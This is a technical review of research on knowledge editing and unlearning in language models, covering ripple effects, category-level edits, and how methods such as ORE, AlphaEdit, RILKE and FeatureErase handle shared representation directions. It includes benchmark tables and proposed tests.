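An edit can also fail because the model doesn't update other facts that should change with it. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* uses the RippleEdits benchmark, which scores this failure separately from unwanted changes. Some of its questions test whether the edit carries over to logical consequences, two-step questions and other names for the same subject. Others test whether facts about the subject that don't depend on the edit stay the same, and whether the model keeps other valid answers to the edited question.

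*PropMEND* (2025) reports that on this benchmark existing methods do well when the right answer appears word for word in the inserted fact, but hardly improve the model's answers to other questions. PropMEND trains a network to adjust the weight update so that the model also correctly answers questions about the fact's consequences, and does substantially better.

The category changes in the benchmark by Powell and colleagues, which cover 164 subjects in 41 categories, directly test whether an edit spreads to the properties that should change with it. After fine-tuning, Llama-2 7B gave the new category 98% of the time but got those properties right only 23% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

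ROME produced the new category only 78% of the time, which partly explains its consistency score of 0.43. If the failed edits left the unedited model's rate of 14% in place, the successful ones must have got about 51% of those properties right. So when ROME moves the cobra into the category of dogs, about half of what distinguishes dogs from snakes seems to change too, although the edit specifies only the category. This is what one would expect if the new value contained part of a category direction, though the benchmark tests only answers and not vectors. Edits to unusual subjects spread slightly better than edits to typical ones (45% against 40%). Every edit stayed within a broad group such as animals or vehicles.

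### Redefining a category

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, edited the category instead of its members. They gave each of 452 concepts, with 8,767 instances in total, the definition of another concept. After redefining "publisher", for example, they asked the model whether Victoria University Press was still a publisher. The table shows the results for Llama-2 7B Chat when the new definition came from a related concept. The last column is the net share of instances that the model no longer placed in the category.

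| Method | New definition produced | Instances moved out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 0.7% |
| ROME | 92.5% | 32.7% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 30.8% |
| New definition in the prompt | 89.2% | 3.8% |

Llama had the best result of the four models. In Mistral 7B, no method moved more than 17% of the instances. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) used ROME to make many such edits in a row. Few instances left their old categories, and both the edits and the model's general abilities got worse faster than with ordinary facts.

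The low numbers make sense because a weight edit changes what a layer returns for a particular key. Editing "publisher" changes the output for that word's key, and Victoria University Press has a different key. Unless the two keys overlap, the edit affects the press only if the model works out from the definition whether the press is a publisher. Replacing the definition is therefore different from changing the direction that all publishers share.

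Different kinds of knowledge may also be stored in different layers. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a rule's formula and description depend mostly on earlier layers, while specific applications of the rule depend more on middle layers. Editing the two groups of layers separately worked much better on rules than existing methods. If categories behave like rules, a single edit to a category's definition would miss its instances for this reason too.

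### Spreading too far or not far enough

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested both directions on one hierarchy. They used GPT-4o to build sets of linked facts in biology, economics, history and physics, with broad concepts at the top and specific entities at the bottom. They then updated facts at each level in 13 models, using either AlphaEdit or ReLearn. ReLearn is an unlearning method that trains a model to forget chosen facts, and here they also used it to replace them.

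They classified failures in the models' open-ended answers. The categories can overlap, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change spreads to related facts that should stay | 35% | 15% |
| Old fact survives | 20% | 35% |
| Updated and related facts contradict each other | 30% | 12% |

Editing tends to spread too far, while unlearning tends not to spread far enough. Updates to specific entities could reach nearly perfect accuracy, but updates to the broadest concepts levelled off lower because many other facts depend on those concepts. Luo and colleagues say in one place that editing spreads too far most often at the higher levels, and in another that it does so at the lower levels, so it is unclear whether edits to a whole category or to its members do more damage.

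### Categories made of invented words

With real entities, it is hard to separate the effect of a shared category from the effects of similar names or facts in the training data. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Latent Taxonomies* by using invented words. They arranged eight entities in a tree, where entities on the same branch share some properties, and mixed sentences about them into the continued training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. No sentence named a category, so only the shared properties indicated the grouping.

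The researchers then added a new property for one entity and measured how probable the model found it for the entity's closest relative. For comparison, they measured how probable the model found properties of entities in other categories. New properties spread more strongly within a category than across categories, but this difference disappeared when the researchers removed the common properties from the training text. The entities' names and the sentence templates can't explain the difference, because the researchers drew the templates at random from one pool and assigned new words to the tree in each of three runs.

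Training also changed the entities' vectors. Clustering the middle-layer vectors of OLMo 2 1B recovered the whole tree after training but not before. The effect faded once the sentences stopped appearing in the training text.

This is the strongest evidence here that a shared category is enough to make a change to one entity affect another. However, it comes from ordinary training, which adjusts all the weights over thousands of steps, rather than from an edit to one matrix. The tree was also tiny and had no exceptions.

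With the same training text, the spread was weaker in larger models. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise each fact quickly and rely less on the category. This may also hold for edits, which they did not test. When they regrouped the entities into a second, conflicting tree, the models lost the old grouping but learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the first. Even thousands of training steps did not move entities between categories cleanly, so the partial success of single edits in Powell and colleagues' benchmark is less surprising.

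### Removing an entity

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, found that making a model unlearn some entities can also damage its knowledge of others. The damage was greatest for entities whose internal representations strongly overlapped with those of the unlearned ones. It was substantial in a Llama model and usually smaller in a Qwen model. Knowledge of unrelated entities was damaged much less, and unlearning the same number of randomly chosen entities did far less selective harm.

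This is compatible with the finding by Luo and colleagues that unlearning spreads too little, because unlearning can miss facts that depend on the target and still harm knowledge of entities that overlap with it. Luo and colleagues tested the dependent facts, whereas Li and colleagues tested entities chosen for their overlap with the target.

Li and colleagues attribute the damage to superposition and stress that the entities don't have to be related in meaning. They show that overlap predicts damage, but they don't separate the overlapping pairs by cause. Some pairs may belong to the same category, and others may have similar names, like the pairs Hu and colleagues found in GPT-J.

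### Which failures does a common category predict?

If category directions cause a failure, the damage should be concentrated in the edited category. After a batch of edits to the capitals of 100 countries, the model should make more mistakes about the capitals of other countries than about who wrote particular novels, and the mistakes should lean towards whatever the edits have in common. If crowding is the cause, small errors should be scattered over unrelated facts and should shrink in wider models. If similar names are the cause, an edit to Asia the continent should damage facts about Asia the band but do little damage to facts about other bands.

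By these criteria, the failures with several edits to one subject and with several correct answers come from one key having to map to several values, not from categories. Redefining a concept fails to carry over to its instances for nearly the opposite reason, which is that the concept and its instances overlap too little at the point of the edit. The drop on capitals is the best candidate for a category effect in weight editing, but nobody has yet separated the effect of the category from those of the template and the relation. For unlearning, the data may already exist. Sorting the damaged entities by whether they share a category, a last token or neither with a removed entity would show how much of the harm each kind of overlap explains.

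## Tests of editing methods that avoid shared directions

If a shared direction carries an edit from one band to the next, an edit that avoids that direction should do less damage. Some editing methods rely on this idea, while others let similar facts use the same few directions. Their scores are useful evidence about entanglement only if the tests separate the effect of the directions from each method's other effects.

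### Subtracting what similar facts have in common

Yu and colleagues built Orthogonal Representation Editing (ORE) after finding that MEMIT failed more often on capital cities than on unrelated facts. ORE leaves the model's weights alone and trains a small extra module that changes the residual stream at four layers. It works as follows:

1. Draw 2,000 facts from zsRE and CounterFact that follow the same prompt pattern as the edits but have other subjects and answers, and record the model's vector for each.
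2. Find the four main directions of these vectors by principal component analysis. They form the columns of a matrix U, and Yu and colleagues treat the space they span as the part that such facts have in common.
3. Give the model two full statements, one with its current answer and one with the new answer. The edit vector Δ is the vector at the last token of the new statement minus the one at the last token of the old statement.
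4. Subtract the part of Δ that lies in the common space.
5. Train the module to move the vector for the edited prompt towards its original value plus what remains of Δ.

Step 4 is the projection:

remaining edit = Δ − UUᵀΔ

The module passes the vector through a 128-number bottleneck and a nonlinear step, then adds the result to the residual stream. A gate, either open or shut for each token, controls whether the module adds anything. The gate is trained to open on the subject's name and stay shut elsewhere. Two further training terms reward the new answer and penalise changes on unrelated prompts.

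Suppose a vector has three coordinates. The first measures how much the text resembles a typical statement about a band's genre, the second is positive for rock and negative for jazz, and the third identifies the band. Let the vector be (4, 2, 1) for the rock statement about the Beatles and (7, −2, 1) for the jazz statement. Then Δ = (3, −4, 0). If U contains only the first axis, UUᵀΔ is (3, 0, 0), and subtracting it from Δ leaves (0, −4, 0). Adding this to a Beatles vector whose genre coordinate is 2 changes that coordinate to −2, so the vector now represents the Beatles as a jazz band.

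Now suppose that the direction in U also points partly towards jazz, say (0.8, −0.6, 0). Its dot product with Δ is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, so the projection removes (3.84, −2.88, 0) and leaves (−0.84, −1.12, 0). The genre coordinate falls only from 2 to 0.88, and the Beatles are still a rock band. In general, if c is the cosine similarity between Δ and its own projection onto the common space, the length that remains is

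√(1 − c²) × length of Δ

Here c is 0.96, so 28% of the length is left.

This could easily happen in practice, because principal components are the directions along which samples differ most. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average vector, which removes anything all the samples share equally. Among statements about bands' genres, the largest remaining difference could well be between rock and jazz. The two statements behind Δ also differ only in their answers, so "musical group" mostly cancels before the projection. Most of what the projection removes is then part of the difference between the answers. The risk is smaller if the 2,000 facts cover many relations, since the main directions may then separate people from places instead of one genre from another.

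ORE can also recover from a projection that removes something the edit needs. The projected vector is only a training target, and the term that rewards the new answer can lead the module to restore the removed part. High efficacy therefore doesn't prove that the removed part was irrelevant to the edit.

### How much the subtraction contributes

These are the scores after 2,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B. ORE extends an older technique, ReFT (representation fine-tuning), by adding a gate, a nonlinear step and a projection. The first row comes from Suresh and Hariharan, and the others from Yu and colleagues.

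| Method | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generality | CounterFact specificity | zsRE efficacy | zsRE generality | zsRE specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.80 | 10.58 | 89.48 | 37.02 | 36.33 | 31.89 |
| ReFT | 83.50 | 52.32 | 40.26 | 47.65 | 46.48 | 22.82 |
| MEMIT | 94.55 | 69.55 | 88.31 | 87.13 | 84.18 | 32.11 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.85 | 92.90 | 67.28 | 87.37 | 83.93 | 31.95 |
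| ORE | 98.70 | 92.21 | 83.10 | 94.20 | 88.98 | 29.90 |

On CounterFact, ORE matches AlphaEdit on efficacy and generality and does much less damage to neighbouring facts. MEMIT damages them even less, but its edits often fail on paraphrases. On zsRE, ORE is weaker at leaving unrelated facts unchanged. Its specificity there is two points below the unedited model's, and in Qwen2.5-7B it scored 35.37, compared with 41.72 for MEMIT. Yu and colleagues attribute this to ORE's soft constraints on the vectors, which isolate an edit less strictly than a constraint on the weights.

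The AlphaEdit row may not be comparable with the MEMIT row. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports almost the same three CounterFact scores for the method as the table does (98.90, 94.22 and 67.88), but after 2,000 edits made in 20 successive batches. In that test, MEMIT's specificity was 51.56, compared with 88.31 in the table. Yu and colleagues' figures for 5,000 edits also look odd compared with those for 2,000. AlphaEdit's specificity rises to 84.69 and its generality falls to 75.15, whereas more edits should lower both. ORE's specificity falls from 83.10 to 76.63, and MEMIT's hardly changes.

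In an ablation that removed one part of ORE at a time, the projection made little difference. With 1,000 zsRE edits, removing the training term that uses the projected vector lowered efficacy from 95.54 to 93.34 and generality from 92.18 to 88.77. Removing the gate instead lowered generality more, to 85.78. Both drops are much smaller than the gap of more than 40 points between ORE and ReFT, so most of the improvement over ReFT probably comes from the combination of the other parts and the training.

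Specificity didn't fall without the projection (29.18, against 29.03 with it). This is consistent with the closed-form edit, where the share of a change that reaches another entity depends on how much the two keys overlap. ORE's projection changes what the module writes but not which inputs trigger it. It can stop an edit from pushing along a common direction, but if the gate opens for the Rolling Stones, the edit still affects them.

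On the capital-city facts, ORE reached 92% efficacy, compared with 56% to 71% for MEMIT, and its edit vectors had one-sixth of MEMIT's cosine similarity with the common space. The lower similarity is weak evidence, because ORE's training explicitly minimises that overlap. The higher efficacy is stronger evidence, but ORE also beat MEMIT by seven points on ordinary zsRE facts, where no category is common to all the edits, so part of its advantage may have another source. Attributing the rest to the projection would require comparing ORE's efficacy on the capitals with and without it.

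### Protecting the directions of existing facts

AlphaEdit, by Fang and colleagues, builds on the weight-editing method MEMIT. It multiplies the weight change by a projection matrix P that removes the input directions used by existing facts. For any key k made up only of those directions, Pk = 0, so the layer's output stays the same however large the weight change is.

To find the directions in use, AlphaEdit collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, sums kkᵀ over them, and computes the eigenvectors of the sum. Eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.01 count as in use, and the rest span the "null space", where edits may act. AlphaEdit replaces MEMIT's penalty for changing old facts with a penalty on the size of the weight change and another on disturbing earlier edits.

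The cost of the constraint is easy to calculate for a single edit. Let q = Pk* be the part of the edited key that lies in the null space. The edit then delivers this fraction of the requested change:

‖q‖² / (‖q‖² + 1)

Take the two bands again, with keys three times as long as before:

Beatles = (2.4, 1.8, 0)

Stones = (2.4, 0, 1.8)

If the "musical group" axis is protected, q is (0, 1.8, 0). The Beatles receive 3.24/4.24, or 76%, of the change, and the Stones receive none because the two bands' keys no longer overlap. If the axis isn't protected, the Beatles receive 90% of the change and the Stones receive 64% as much as the Beatles. If only 1% of the Beatles' squared key length lay outside the protected directions, they would receive 8% of the change.

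The constraint that protects the Stones can therefore also block the edit to the Beatles. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) makes this point about keys with a large component in the directions that existing keys use most. *Steer2Edit* (2026) gives an extreme case outside factual editing. The researchers used AlphaEdit to make Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse harmful requests while protecting the directions that harmless prompts use, and the safety score rose by only 0.4 points. They attribute this to the null-space constraint, but they also edited only one layer, while the method they compared it with edits all of them.

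Conversely, AlphaEdit doesn't protect a direction at all if it is too rare in the Wikipedia sample to count as in use. MEMIT's whitening has the same weakness, but it applies a gradual penalty where AlphaEdit applies a cut-off. The test results fit this explanation. When Suresh and Hariharan repeated the LLaMA-3-8B experiment, specificity fell to 68.96 on CounterFact's neighbouring entities but rose slightly, to 32.93, on zsRE's unrelated facts. Neighbours can depend on finer directions that a general sample hardly contains. However, CounterFact's false answers probably need larger changes too, and the drop in Qwen2.5-3B was only four points.

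Edits can still affect the protected directions, because an eigenvalue just under the cut-off is small but not zero. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured how much AlphaEdit changes the layer's outputs for knowledge it should preserve in LLaMA-3-8B. The changes grew with the number of edits and often exceeded MEMIT's.

AlphaEdit also showed the drop on capital cities despite its constraint, as the earlier model of a batch predicts. In both methods, how strongly one answer is distinguished from another depends on the part of each key that the countries don't share. Protecting the "country" direction doesn't change that part, so it can't help the language model separate Lima from Tokyo.

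*ROSE* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an editing method for models that also take images, protects earlier edits instead of Wikipedia facts. It records the directions of each edited input and removes them from every later update. In the two-band example, an edit to the Stones after one to the Beatles could still use the part of the Stones' key that remains after this removal, which has 77% of the key's length. That share would never fall below 60%, however many bands were edited first, because part of each band's key is not shared with the others. This constraint doesn't protect unedited bands, so ROSE adds a gate that sends unrelated inputs to the original weights.

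### A stricter test and a method without shared directions

The comparisons so far mostly measure whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, tested whether the model actually gave the new answer and whether it answered other questions exactly as it had before the edit. In a long series of CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit produced the new answer 71% of the time and 64% on paraphrases, and left 53% of other answers unchanged. MEMIT fell to nearly zero on all three measures.

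Their own method, LightEdit, stores the edited facts as text. A classifier picks the facts relevant to a question, and LightEdit adds them to the prompt and lowers the probability of the model's old answer. It scored 99.7%, 81% and 98%. Since LightEdit changes neither weights nor vectors, its edits can't spread through overlapping keys. It does depend on choosing the right fact, and similar names can still cause mistakes there.

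### Letting similar facts share a subspace

RILKE, a method by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, takes nearly the opposite approach to ORE. It groups similar facts and gives each group a single module that writes to the same few directions. The module, which comes from ReFT, changes a vector h at one middle layer:

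new h = h + Rᵀ(Ah + b − Rh)

The rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors, and after the change the vector's coordinates along them are Ah + b. R therefore determines which directions the module changes, and A and b set the new values along those directions. Two facts can use the same R and still produce different answers. Suppose R contains only the genre direction, with rock positive and jazz negative, and an identity coordinate in h is +1 for the Beatles and −1 for the Stones. If A multiplies that coordinate by −2, the module writes −2 (jazz) for the Beatles and +2 (rock) for the Stones.

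RILKE stores the vector of every edited question. For each new question, a router finds the most similar stored vector and applies its module if the cosine similarity is above 0.9. Otherwise, the model runs unchanged. At scale, more than 93% of paraphrased questions reached the right module, and the router rejected more than 98% of irrelevant ones.

Liu and colleagues tested 1,000 edits on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using questions with long, free-form answers. The score is the semantic similarity between the model's answer and the target, where 1 is a perfect match.

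| Version | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One module per fact | 1.000 | 0.963 | 96.1 MiB |
| One module per group of similar facts | 0.999 | 0.901 | 29.4 MiB |

Sharing reduced storage by more than two-thirds but lowered the score on paraphrases by six points. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU was about 0.62 in both versions, close to the unedited model's 0.633.

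To test whether sharing works because the facts are similar, the researchers trained modules on single facts, on groups of similar facts and on random groups. For 91 of 100 sampled facts, the fact's own module changed the vector more like the similar group's module than like the random group's. This supports the idea that related facts need related changes. It doesn't show that a category direction is responsible, because the researchers grouped facts by the vector at the end of the question, which also reflects the question's wording.

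Sharing worked less well when the facts arrived one at a time. In ten groups averaging 13 facts each, training on all the facts together gave a score of 1.000 on the edited questions, while training on them one at a time gave 0.742. Later facts apparently overwrote part of what the module had learned. To correct this, RILKE periodically retrains a group's module on all of its facts, which a one-off edit to the model's weights can't do.

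RILKE's scores aren't directly comparable with ORE's, even on zsRE. After 3,000 edits, RILKE scored 0.99 for efficacy, 0.71 for generality (accuracy on paraphrases) and 0.94 for specificity. ORE's specificity was about 30 after 2,000 edits, but its test counts correct answers, and even the unedited model scores only 32. RILKE's test appears to count unchanged answers, since two other methods that leave most inputs alone scored a perfect 1.00. ORE was clearly better on paraphrases, at 89%, though on a different version of the model.

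### Erasing features instead of neurons

The search for neurons specific to one attribute failed largely because neurons represent several things at once. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, studied features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons in Google's Gemma 2 models. In the 2B model, switching off the features most active on a fact lowered the probability of the right answer by 85%, compared with 45% for neurons. The comparison somewhat favours features, because switching them off also replaces the model's vector with the autoencoder's imperfect copy.

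A sparse autoencoder isn't part of the model, so switching off one of its features doesn't permanently change the model. FeatureErase instead edits the model's weights. It measures how strongly each feature's direction involves each neuron of an MLP layer, selects the neurons above a threshold of 0.1, and sets the corresponding weights in the layer's second matrix to zero.

Chen and colleagues tested FeatureErase on invented private data. They generated 1,500 phone numbers, home addresses and email addresses, each with six phrasings, and fine-tuned the models on them. They then tried to erase the data with FeatureErase and with an older method that sets the whole output column of each selected neuron to zero.

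| Measure | Gemma 2 2B, features | Gemma 2 2B, neurons | Gemma 2 9B, features | Gemma 2 9B, neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private fact erased | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Still erased when rephrased | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated questions answered correctly | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

FeatureErase did better than the neuron method on every measure, especially on rephrased questions, where the neuron method left most of the private data recoverable. It also raised perplexity only about a third as much. After FeatureErase, the 2B model got 40% of the unrelated questions wrong, but without its score before erasure, it is unclear how many of those errors the erasure caused.

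The gains may not come from features alone, because the two methods also remove different numbers of weights. Chen and colleagues say that FeatureErase removes individual weights rather than whole columns, but their formulas index the rows of the weight matrix by feature, while the rows correspond to output dimensions. This makes it hard to tell which weights within a column the method removes.

Even a perfectly specific feature can correspond to weights that other facts need. In the four-neuron layer described earlier, every neuron has an entry of ½ or −½ in the "rock" direction, well above the threshold in absolute value. FeatureErase would therefore select all four neurons, and setting their weights to zero would also damage "musical group". Feature absorption is also a problem, because the feature for a famous band may represent the band's category in place of a separate category feature.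 FeatureErase can also only delete facts, so it couldn't change the Beatles' genre from rock to jazz.

### Testing the assumptions

Each method depends on a different assumption about shared directions, which a test could show to be false:

| Method | Assumption | Result that would contradict it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ORE | The main directions of similar facts contain little of what an edit needs | Edits fail more often when the projection removes more of Δ |
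| AlphaEdit | Directions that are rare in a general sample matter little to other entities | Other bands change after an edit, in proportion to the overlap that remains in the null space |
| RILKE | Similar facts need changes in the same few directions, but their vectors differ enough for one module to treat them differently | A module for several bands gives one band's new genre to another |
| FeatureErase | The weights behind a fact's features serve few other facts | Erasing one person's phone number also erases other people's |

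For ORE, the test needs no new training. Researchers already have Δ and U for every edit, so they could sort the edits by the share of Δ that the projection removes and compare success rates. They would also need a control for the projection itself. A fairer control would use the four main directions of unrelated facts, such as facts about chemical elements. A random four-dimensional space would not work, because it would remove only about a thousandth of Δ's squared length in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If the unrelated directions worked as well as the directions from similar facts, the benefit would not come from shared meaning.

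A test of AlphaEdit should measure how much the layer's output changes, not just the answer, for bands that were in neither the Wikipedia sample nor the edits. If AlphaEdit protects bands as a category, the output should change about as little for these bands as for novelists. If it doesn't, adding a few hundred bands to the protected sample should reduce the damage to other bands, but might also weaken the edits.

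RILKE's published tests leave out the hardest inputs for its router. MMLU questions look nothing like the edited ones, so the router can reject them easily. A question about the Rolling Stones' genre, worded like an edited question about the Beatles, might pass the 0.9 threshold, and the router would then apply the Beatles module to the wrong band. Asking such a question after each edit would show whether the router separates entities or only topics.

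FeatureErase's existing dataset could be used to test whether erasing one person's data damages other people's. Its invented people get their names from 30 first names and 30 surnames, so many share a first name or surname, and each of the three kinds of private data has 500 entries. Someone could erase one person's phone number, then ask for the phone numbers and addresses of people with the same surname and of people with no name in common. Losses among people with the same surname would suggest that similar names were the cause. Losses of phone numbers in both groups, but not addresses, would show that the method had removed weights used for phone numbers in general.
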